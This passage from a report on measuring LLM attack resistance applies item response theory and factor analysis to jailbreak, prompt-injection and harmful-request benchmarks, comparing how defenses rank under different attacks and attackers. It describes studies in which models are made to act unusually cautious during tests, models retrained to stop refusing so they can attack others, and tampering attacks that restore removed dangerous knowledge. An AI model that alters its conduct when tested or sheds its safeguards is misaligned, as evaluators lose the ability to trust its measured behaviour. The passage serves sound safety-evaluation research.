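The Rasch model also assumes that a defense's position and an attack's position add or subtract to give the result. Measurement theorists have worked out what a table must look like for any such scale to exist. According to *Fundamental Measurement*, earlier theorists thought that measuring a property required a physical way of adding it, as when two rods are laid end to end. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a certain pattern in the joint effects of two factors is enough.

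In the second invented table of the opening section, the defenses ranked in the same order for every attack, but the gaps between their success rates were irregular. Replacing the success rates 2, 5, 10, 40, 50, 60, 65 and 95 with the numbers 0 to 7, in that order, makes every cell equal to an attack score of 0, 2 or 5 plus a defense score of 0, 1 or 2, so the interaction came from the choice of units.

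Luce and Tukey's cancellation conditions identify tables that no change of units can make additive. Single cancellation requires the defenses to rank in the same order under every attack, and the attacks to rank in the same order against every defense. Double cancellation concerns the sizes of the differences between them. The table below, which again shows the percentage of attacks that succeed, satisfies single cancellation but violates double cancellation.

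| | Defense A | Defense B | Defense C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Attack 2 | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Attack 3 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

Attack 1 beats defense B more often (30%) than attack 2 beats defense A (20%). If attack and defense scores add, the step in score from A to B must be bigger than the step from attack 1 to attack 2. Attack 2 beats defense C more often (70%) than attack 3 beats B (60%), so the step from B to C must be bigger than the step from attack 2 to attack 3. The step from A to C must then be bigger than the step from attack 1 to attack 3, which means attack 1 should beat C more often than attack 3 beats A. But attack 1 beats C 40% of the time and attack 3 beats A 50% of the time, so additive scores cannot fit these results.

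All three attacks still rank the defenses A, B, C, so a consistent ranking is a weaker requirement than an additive scale. If only the ranking holds, a buyer can trust that A is better than B, but a claim that one defense is twice as far ahead as another has no fixed meaning.

Perline and colleagues describe how to check both conditions. For single cancellation, they compute Kendall's W once for the rows and once for the columns, and look for values near 1. For double cancellation, they count the violations across every block of three rows and three columns. Fang and colleagues' table of 30 jailbreaks and ten models has 487,200 such blocks. Passing both checks is necessary for an additive scale but doesn't guarantee one. When success rates are noisy, some blocks will fail by chance.

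### Software returns a ranking either way

Software can fit an item response model even when none of these conditions hold. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) acknowledges that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce an additive scale in Luce and Tukey's sense.

In the opening section's third invented table, each attack ranked the defenses differently. The Rasch model still produces a single ranking of B, A, C, with a resistance score for each. These scores look normal, and the poor fit shows only when you compare the model's predictions with individual cells. The model predicts that attack 3 beats defense C 58% of the time, but the true rate in the table is 25%. With 100 attempts per cell, the prediction is off by more than six standard errors.

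A Rasch model fitted by maximum likelihood exactly reproduces each attack's and each defense's average success rate. A tester who checks only these averages therefore learns almost nothing about whether one scale is enough.

Perline and colleagues give a real example of misfit that summary statistics can miss. The US Board of Parole used nine yes-or-no facts about convicts to predict how they would do on parole. On the records of 490 convicts, the Rasch model's overall misfit statistic was 0.91, where 1 is the expected value and higher is worse. Eight of the nine items also passed individually. But six of the nine differed in difficulty between convicts with low and high totals. Among convicts with three points, 39% had the point for recent employment and 18% had the point for few earlier imprisonments. Among those with six points, the figures were 58% and 95%.

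A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a test-taker's pattern of results is given its overall score, so it can flag a defense that stops strong attacks but fails against weak ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used such a statistic to detect language models they had told to be extra cautious during a test. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of runs in which the extra caution covered only the model's weakest category of harm. It caught 35% of runs in which the caution covered every category, because a uniformly more cautious model looks like an ordinary one with a higher score.

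Restricting the discrimination parameter $a$ to positive values can also hide a reversal. If an attack beats the more resistant defenses more often than the less resistant ones, its $a$ should be negative. Many fitting procedures force $a$ to be positive, so they give that attack a value close to zero, as they would an attack that succeeds at random. An analyst can tell these cases apart by refitting the attack without the restriction or plotting its success rate against the defenses' scores.

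No real table will fit the model perfectly. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* points out that any exact test of the cancellation conditions will reject them given enough data, because no behavior depends on only one trait. It is useful to measure how large the misfit is and check whether it changes the order of any defenses that matter. Researchers can also fit models with several dimensions and see whether they predict better, which the next section covers.

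### Estimating the scale from few defenses

Neither $\theta$ nor $b$ can be observed directly, so software estimates them together by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. Local independence makes this manageable because the probability of the whole table is then the product of the probabilities of its cells. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to every $\theta$ and every $b$ changes no prediction. Software typically fixes the scale by assuming that resistances follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 1.5 describes a defense relative to the others in the study.

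Red-teaming data have many prompts and few defenses, whereas an exam has thousands of pupils and perhaps 50 questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tests models on logical proofs, estimates two parameters for each item from only 24 yes-or-no responses. Even if every $\theta$ were known and $a$ were known to be 1, 24 responses would leave a standard error of at least 0.41 on the item's difficulty. The standard error on a defense's $\theta$ can be as small as 0.06 if the defense faces 1,000 attacks with $a = 1$.

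Some estimates grow without limit. If an attack beats every defense below some level and none above it, a steeper curve always fits better, so $a$ goes to infinity. If no defense ever resists an attack, $b$ goes to infinity. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when $a$ is near zero, the difficulty is an unstable ratio. Many programs fit a line $a\theta + d$ and calculate $b$ as $-d/a$. With $d$ at −0.1, a discrimination of 0.05 gives a difficulty of 2, and 0.01 gives 10.

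The standard remedy is a prior, an assumption built into the fit that extreme values are unlikely. To measure how much this helps, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. Without priors, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. So even with priors, some of the top items' measured discrimination is due to chance.

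The choice of software also matters. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tried several programs on six large benchmarks with 2,211 language models. The widely used R package mirt failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks, so having many models does not guarantee a successful fit. In simulations, where the true parameters were known, the Python package py-irt recovered them substantially less accurately than the other methods.

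Unstable estimates of the attacks' parameters can still give a stable ranking of defenses. In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), Zhou, Huang and colleagues fitted a four-parameter model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 questions testing knowledge and reasoning. Three of the four conventional estimation methods predicted only about 71% or 72% of individual answers correctly, yet gave rankings from two halves of the test data that differed in just one of 66 pairs of models. The ranking was stable because each model had answered thousands of questions, even though each question had at most 12 answers. Both halves contained the same kinds of questions, so new kinds could still change the order.

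### Choosing attacks one at a time

Once a tester has a bank of attacks with known parameters, a new defense doesn't have to face all of them. How much one attack reveals about a defense depends on its Fisher information,

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the defense resists. This is largest when $P$ is 50%, because a result that was nearly certain in advance teaches little. It also grows with the square of the discrimination. At its most informative point, the sharp attack from the earlier example has an information of 1, while the blunt attack never exceeds 0.0625, so it takes 16 uses of the blunt attack to match one use of the sharp attack. For a very resistant defense at $\theta=4$, the blunt attack is over 20 times more informative, because the sharp attack almost never succeeds there.

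Information adds up across attacks, and the standard error of $\theta$ is roughly one over the square root of the total. Computerized adaptive testing uses information to choose each attack. It starts with a guess for the defense's resistance, often zero, then runs the most informative attack, updates the guess from the result and repeats. A defense that resists a moderate attack will usually get a harder one next. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook estimates that an adaptive test needs a third to a half as many items as a fixed one, and suggests 30 to 50 attacks per model.

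(Adaptive testing is different from an adaptive attack. The test picks from finished prompts and never rewrites one to suit the defense. Where attackers do choose or rewrite their prompts, the statistical model needs a further term for the attacker's skill.)

The selection rule favors attacks with high discrimination, meaning those whose results agree with the overall order of the defenses. An attack that reverses the order ends up with a discrimination near zero, so an adaptive test will hardly ever include it. The shorter the test, the less likely it is to reveal a defense's unusual weakness.

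### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Two include adversarial prompts, two consist mainly of direct harmful requests, and two are multiple-choice tests. In one of these tests, WMDP, a correct answer to a question about dangerous biology counts as unsafe. The researchers scored every response as either safe or unsafe and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark.

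To test the short versions, they repeatedly set ten language models aside, estimated the item parameters from the others and chose items adaptively for the ten. They compared the resulting ranking with the full-benchmark ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the smallest number of items they tried at which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90. It also gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items, scored by simple averages.

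| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items needed for 0.90 | Random items, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed by 99.9% on AIR-Bench and by at least 80% on the other benchmarks where it reached 0.90. The HarmBench result is not evidence for the method, because random selection did as well there. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. One plausible reason is that setting aside ten of the 29 models left only 19 responses to estimate each item's two parameters. The researchers also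 fitted their item response models with py-irt, which did poorly in Qu and colleagues' simulations.

A correlation of 0.90 between two rankings still leaves room for many small differences in rank. With ten models, swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list still gives a correlation of 0.94. A developer may be able to use a six-item test to check whether a new version has become much worse, but not to determine which of two models ranked next to each other is safer.

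Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models that have nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated resistances ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the logistic scale, which puts safety rates of 95.7% and 99.9% 3.8 units apart. The difference is real, because the first rate means about 43 failures in 1,000 and the second means one. At the top of the scale, however, a single response can change the estimate a lot. If every item had a discrimination of 1, a model expected to fail once in 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.7, before allowing for mistakes by the judge. The fitted scores ranked the models almost exactly as the raw safety rates did, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark, so IRT mostly changed the spacing between models.

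None of this tests whether one dimension is enough. The researchers checked fit by comparing predicted and observed safety rates for each item, averaged over all the models, on the same data used for the fit. The typical error was at most 4 percentage points. A table full of reversals can still pass that check, as the invented example did despite an error of 33 points in one cell. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, and that a model could withstand direct harmful requests yet be open to prompt injection. They also caution that the item parameters describe a particular set of models and are not fixed properties of the prompts. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' larger study, likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, which rules out the Rasch model's single order of items there but is not evidence against a single order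 of models.

High agreement between a short test and the full benchmark shows that the benchmark contains redundant items, but not whether its ranking would hold for other attacks. A few well-chosen prompts from Conley and Chang's single-prompt set could probably reproduce their full single-prompt ranking, and would mislead a buyer about multi-turn attacks as badly as the full set does. To test the scale itself, a researcher would have to estimate the defenses' resistances from some families of attacks and then predict the defenses' order under a family left out of the fit.

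## How many kinds of robustness the data show

If defended models differ along a single dimension of robustness, a model that resists one set of attacks well should also resist the others well, apart from noise. If they differ along several, some tests will agree closely with each other and poorly with the rest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that looked for these patterns have found one dimension, two or three, or none. The results differ mostly because the researchers tested different things, and partly because one dimension can explain most of the variation in a set of scores even when many pairs of models swap ranks between tests.

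### What factor analysis counts

Suppose two benchmarks score the same models, and the scores on each are rescaled to have a variance of 1. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of $\rho$, their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are uncorrelated and have variances of $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, which are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. When $\rho$ is 0.7, these are 1.7 and 0.3, so the sum accounts for 85% of the total variance, and one number per model seems to describe most of what the two benchmarks measure.

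Principal component analysis extends this to any number of tests. It finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, then the next largest among sums uncorrelated with it, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but models only the variation that the tests share.

Analysts use several rules to decide how many factors to keep. A common one is to keep a single factor if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. Another, parallel analysis, keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those from random data of the same size. Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) should be below about 0.06. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures the improvement over assuming that the tests are unrelated, should be above 0.95.

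### From correlations to reversals

None of these rules measures how often two models change places. The correlation does, if both abilities follow normal distributions across models. Pick two models at random and take the gap between them on each ability. The two gaps also have a correlation of $\rho$, and the models reverse when the gaps have opposite signs. Now plot the two gaps as a point, and stretch the plot until the cloud of possible points is circular. The regions where the signs differ become two wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos(\rho)$, in a full circle of $2\pi$. The share of pairs reversed is therefore

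$$\frac{2\arccos(\rho)}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation | Variance in first component | Ratio of eigenvalues | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 3.0 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 5.7 | 25% |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 17.2 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 39 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 199 | 4.5% |

A quarter of all pairs reverse even when the first component explains 85% of the variance, so that share is weaker support for a single score than it looks. The three-to-one rule is weaker still, since a third of pairs reverse when two abilities only just pass it.

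Reversals are most common among models that are close in ability. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.7, a model that leads another by a quarter of a standard deviation on one ability is behind on the other 43% of the time. With a lead of two standard deviations, that falls to 8%. A developer choosing between similar models therefore faces far more reversals than average.

Some of the reversals come from measurement noise, which lowers the correlation between tests. Two tests of the same ability would correlate at only 0.89 if noise made up 11% of the variance in each test's scores. The conversions below therefore describe measured scores, and reversals in the underlying abilities would usually be less common.

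### Harm topics share one dimension

Models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, which contains 315 requests on 18 harm topics, each in ten languages. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. They collected ten responses from each configuration to every request in each language, about 1.9 million in all, and had GPT-5.2 judge them. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, which suggests that the results mainly reflect a single kind of robustness.

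The reported Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) measure is 0.942, close to its maximum of 1. KMO indicates whether the tests share enough variation for factor analysis to be worthwhile. It can be just as high when the tests share two factors, so the eigenvalue ratio is better evidence for one dimension.

Zhang and colleagues fitted one resistance per configuration, then checked whether the remaining errors on different requests were correlated. The average correlation was 0.027 for requests on the same topic and 0.004 for requests on different topics, far below the 0.2 that analysts usually treat as a problem. A configuration therefore doesn't seem to need separate resistances for different topics, such as weapons and fraud.

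A ratio of 7.37 is still compatible with a fair number of reversals. The same ratio would appear if half the requests measured one ability and half measured another, both without noise, and the two abilities had a correlation of 0.76. About 22% of pairs would then reverse order between the two abilities. The small leftover correlations make a split by topic unlikely, but the requests could divide in some other way.

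The 61 configurations also provide fewer than 61 independent data points, because they come from only 16 models and changing the randomness settings barely changed a model's resistance. Eight configurations, all versions of Grok without step-by-step reasoning, were much weaker than the rest, with an average resistance of −0.36 compared with 0.92 overall. One group that fails more on every topic raises the correlations between all the topics, even if the other models rank differently from topic to topic.

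On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31 and the KMO was 0.897, and Zhang and colleagues call the case for a single dimension "borderline". They had 53 configurations and only one response per request, so noise may explain part of the drop. When they simulated data with exactly one true factor, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per request, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty.

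They also cite research that found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a language model's internal activations. That finding is about how each model refuses, and models could each have such a direction but still differ in which requests trigger it.

### Languages do not

The one-dimensional result applies to topics. For languages, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the two-parameter model that allows each configuration a different resistance in every language. The probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

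$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big).$$

- $\alpha_i$ is the request's discrimination.
- $\theta_j$ is the configuration's resistance in English.
- $\delta_{jL}$ is the change in its resistance in language $L$.
- $\beta_i$ is the request's difficulty in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of language $L$ for all requests.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in language $L$.

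In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. As in the simpler models, the difficulty terms cancel when two configurations face the same request, so only $\delta$ can change their order. The order of two configurations can therefore differ between English and Thai, but by assumption it is the same for every request in Thai.

The term $\tau$ measures differential item functioning, or DIF. A test item has DIF if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group, so an overall gap between groups is not enough. Here the groups are languages. One request about stealing a car was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming up a car, and its $\tau$ there was 8.2 logits. Mistranslations like this produced some of the most extreme values, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

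To separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$, the researchers needed anchors, requests that work the same way in every language. Otherwise they could add 1 to a language's $\gamma$, subtract 1 from all of its $\tau$ values and get the same predictions. They chose the 40 requests with the least sign of DIF and held their $\tau$ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when the shifts went equally in both directions. When half of the requests shifted in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were shifted, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

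Languages had no common order of difficulty across models. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research on less widely used languages. But 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, the attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok's failures to understand the question don't explain this gap, because excluding them changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

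XSafety also had 22 of 53 configurations that did worst in English, but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The pattern therefore depends on the requests as well as the developer.

The order of the configurations changes less than the order of the languages. Zhang and colleagues refitted their model using each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English. The resistance rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, which implies that about 15% of pairs of configurations switch order when the reference language changes.

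### Different benchmarks need at least two dimensions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to look for dimensions of resistance across eight benchmarks. They took the 134 of their 192 models that had a valid score on every item, estimated each model's resistance on each benchmark separately, and analyzed the 134 by 8 table of estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

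The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Parallel analysis kept three factors in one version and two in another, and the RMSEA never indicated a close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual responses. Predictions for language models left out of the fit improved most from one dimension to two, about half as much from two to three, and only slightly from three to four. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They therefore treat "at least two" as the secure result and use three to describe the data.

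They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The conversion to reversals shows how much the choice of tests matters.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests | 0.89 | 15% |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 27% |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two tests behind contextual harm | 0.58 | 30% |
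| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 50% |
| AHB, a harm-refusal test, and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 69% |

Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, doesn't need a dimension of its own. OR-Bench-Hard gives high scores to models that answer such requests, and those scores had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Even the one-dimensional fit put OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end of the scale from the other two. The strictest models rank at the top on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but near the bottom on OR-Bench-Hard, so the same dimension gives two nearly opposite rankings. This is not evidence against a single ranking of models by how hard they are to attack.

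The split among the harm-refusal tests is more relevant, but harder to interpret. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet AdvBench was grouped with Health-ORSC and Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA. The groups also match how the benchmarks are scored. The four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group use a language model as judge, and the two in the contextual-harm group search the response for fixed phrases. The two in the truthfulness group use smaller specialized models, one a classifier and the other a measure of text similarity. Since scoring methods can make different errors on different models, the three groups may partly reflect differences in scoring rather than in safety. Scoring all the harm-refusal responses with the same judge would help separate these explanations.

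### Refusal splits within one benchmark

A study of HarmBench alone avoids that problem because the same two language models judged every response. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The 398 usable items are 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests with a longer piece of context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers asked whether a single resistance value per model predicts held-out responses as well as three values, one for each type of request.

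A single dimension of robustness did not fit the data as well as three. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 72%, compared with 77% for the three-dimensional model. Resistance to direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with resistance to requests with context, which implies that about 21% of pairs rank in the opposite order on the two. For direct and copyright requests, the correlation was 0.451, which implies reversals in about 35% of pairs.

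Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright stands apart because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it in training. A model that never memorized the text can't reproduce it, even if it complies with every request. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests raised the typical probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%. The improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data, so it probably isn't due to chance.

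Fitting problems could explain some of this, though. On the full set, the one-dimensional two-parameter model predicted far worse than the simpler Rasch model, which is odd because the Rasch model is a special case of it. The comparison that excludes copyright relies on the same two-parameter model. The researchers also used py-irt, a package that did poorly in Qu and colleagues' simulations.

Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning between developers. They sorted the models into three bands of similar resistance and checked, within each band, whether the 21 OpenAI models and the 11 Anthropic models passed each item equally often. With one overall score, 13 items showed a difference larger than chance would explain. With separate scores for the three types of request, only one did. Many of the 13 differences may therefore have come from combining different types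 of request into one score. But, as they acknowledge, the separate scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

Differential item functioning (DIF) between developers can change how models rank. An item that is harder only for one developer's models can move them below a rival. DIF between languages does not have this effect, because a badly translated request becomes harder or easier for every model, which leaves their order unchanged.

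### Attack methods have received less study

The studies so far compared requests and benchmarks rather than attack methods. Despite its name, MultiJail consists mostly of plain questions, so its single dimension can't show whether models keep their order under different attack methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared 11 attacks on 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Five attacks changed the prompt, and the other six changed the model itself by altering its internal activations, removing some of its weights or training it further.

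Three principal components covered 89% of the variation in attack success. The prompt attacks correlated closely with one another (0.78 to 0.97), which is equivalent to reversing the order of 8% to 22% of pairs. Attacks that tampered with the model correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. The first component mainly separated two kinds of further training from everything else.

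All 65 models started as Llama 3 8B Instruct. Che and colleagues used eight methods to make it forget dangerous biology, saved eight checkpoints from each training run, and added one published model, so the 65 are not independent defenses. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, which is different from getting a model to answer a request that it would refuse.

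The study's design makes the attacks look more alike than they might otherwise. A checkpoint from early in training has forgotten little, so no attack can restore much, and this alone makes the results of different attacks correlate. The researchers gave more weight to checkpoints where forgetting had worked well, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. They don't describe putting the 11 attacks on a common scale. Without that step, attacks with large effects, such as further training, count for more in the components.

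A repeat of the analysis used jailbreaks on nine versions of the same base model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation. But nine models can produce at most eight components, so a few were bound to account for a large share.

### Why the counts differ

Independently built models seem to share a general tendency to resist or give in to attacks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers with 2,622 prompts, most of them taken from the last turns of multi-turn attacks. A Rasch model predicted a new model's overall attack success rate from its responses to five prompts, with an average error of 12.5 points. The error fell to 10.8 points when the prediction also used how similar the new model's responses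 were to those of models already tested. Responses to harmless prompts predicted success rates about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful prompts.

This shows that one number carries a lot of information about a model's average. Helm and colleagues also found that models differed from each other in similar ways on categories with similar prompts, which a single shared tendency wouldn't explain.

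Agreement is much weaker for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, which means that two benchmarks would order about 43% of model pairs differently. Parallel analysis kept no factors, though that may be due more to the small sample than to a complete lack of common structure.

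In the published scores, the AgentHarm and InjecAgent benchmarks rank 90 of the 153 pairs of models in opposite orders and 58 in the same order, with five ties. Two unrelated rankings would be expected to agree at least as often. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-worst InjecAgent score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it fails at the task.

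AgentHarm agreed much better with a test of the same kind of behavior, resistance to three published jailbreaks. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, but its exact strength is uncertain because the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97).

| Study | Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | Harm topics | One main dimension |
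| Helm and colleagues | 82 from 24 providers | Categories of attack prompt | One number predicts averages well |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | Direct, contextual and copyright requests | More than one |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness benchmarks | At least two |
| Che and colleagues | 65 versions of one base model | Prompt and tampering attacks | Three components cover 89% |
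| Wang and colleagues | 18 | Harmful tasks, prompt injection and risk recognition | No common factor found |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the tests are compared by what a model must do to pass them. Results on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, and results on direct requests and requests with context had a correlation of 0.785. Resistance to prompt injection seems to be a separate ability, which makes sense because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. The agent has to detect that the instruction didn't come from the user, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't necessarily teach it to do that.

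The correlation between tests also depends on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models produces high correlations, because almost any test can separate the extremes. If two tests have a correlation of 0.89 across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.63 among the models in the top tenth on one of them. A study of closely matched models could therefore find much less agreement than Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, even with the same benchmarks.

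Small samples can mislead in either direction. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records that a model correctly recognized in R-Judge. In their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

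None of the six studies tested a wide range of attack methods against many independently built models. Such data would best show how many kinds of attack resistance there are. Fang and colleagues tested a wide enough range of methods, with 30 jailbreaks, but ten models are too few for a factor analysis. A later section instead counts reversals between families of attacks, which requires no assumption about the number of factors.

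## How attacker skill changes measured difficulty

Most of the studies that looked for dimensions of robustness sent every model the same finished prompts. In a red-teaming exercise or a real attack, someone has to write the prompts, and an expert will usually have a higher success rate than a beginner against the same defense. Attacker skill wouldn't change the ranking of defenses if it helped equally against all of them. But some defenses may hold up well against beginners and fail against experts, in which case the ranking depends on who attacks.

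### A term for the attacker

Exams marked by people raise a similar problem, because a mark depends on the pupil, the question and how strict the examiner is. The usual solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes as the Rasch model with extra terms for whatever else may systematically affect the scores. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), for example, the model describes how a given rater scores a given comment on a given survey question. For attacks, the terms are the attacker's skill $s$, the attack's strength $b$ and the defense's resistance $\theta$:

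$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}) = s + b - \theta.$$

When $s = 0$, this is the earlier Rasch model, written for the attacker's success instead of the defense's. Suppose two attackers use an attack of strength 0 on two defenses.

| | Defense A ($\theta=0$) | Defense B ($\theta=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker ($s=-1$) | 27% | 12% |
| Strong attacker ($s=3$) | 95% | 88% |

B is more resistant to both attackers, and the odds of beating A are 2.7 times the odds of beating B in each row. The gap in success rates falls from 15 percentage points with the weak attacker to 7 with the strong one, because success rates can't go above 100%. With 100 attempts per cell, the two defenses are 2.7 standard errors apart with the weak attacker but only 1.9 with the strong one, so the strong attacker's results are weaker evidence that the defenses differ.

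Skill cancels when two defenses face the same attacker, just as attack difficulty does, so this model can't produce a reversal either. To allow one, each defense needs its own slope $k$, which sets how steeply success rises with skill:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}) = k(s + b - \theta).$$

The two-parameter model in the earlier section gave each attack a slope, which let the order of the attacks change while the order of the defenses stayed fixed. Giving each defense a slope lets the order of the defenses change too. Here are two defenses, both with resistance 0, facing an attack of strength 0.

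| | Defense C ($k=2$) | Defense D ($k=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with $s=-1$ | 12% | 38% |
| Attacker with $s=1$ | 88% | 62% |

C is better against the weaker attacker and D is better against the stronger one, although the attack is the same. A filter with one serious flaw might behave like C, since attackers who can find the flaw nearly always get through and others nearly always fail. D is more like a model that occasionally complies, however good the prompt is.

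Whether C or D is the better defense on average depends on the mix of attackers. With three weak attackers for every strong one, the average success rate is 31% against C and 44% against D. With three strong attackers for every weak one, it is 69% against C and 56% against D.

### Language models as attackers

It is easiest to study whether real defenses have different slopes by using language models as attackers, because a researcher can run the same models against many targets. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They retrained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing to write attacks, and used 29 models as targets. For each pair, they ran up to four published methods in which the attacking model writes the prompts, on 50 HarmBench requests with about 25 tries per request.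 They kept the success rate of the most successful method.

Each attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, served as a stand-in for skill. An attacker's average success rate over all targets rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores on the social science parts of the test, such as psychology, predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering parts.

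The researchers then defined a capability gap, $\delta$, as the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's, and fitted a line for each target:

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + c.$$

If $k$ and $c$ were the same for every target, only the gap would matter. The difficulty ranking would then be the same for every attacker, from the target with the lowest MMLU-Pro score to the one with the highest.

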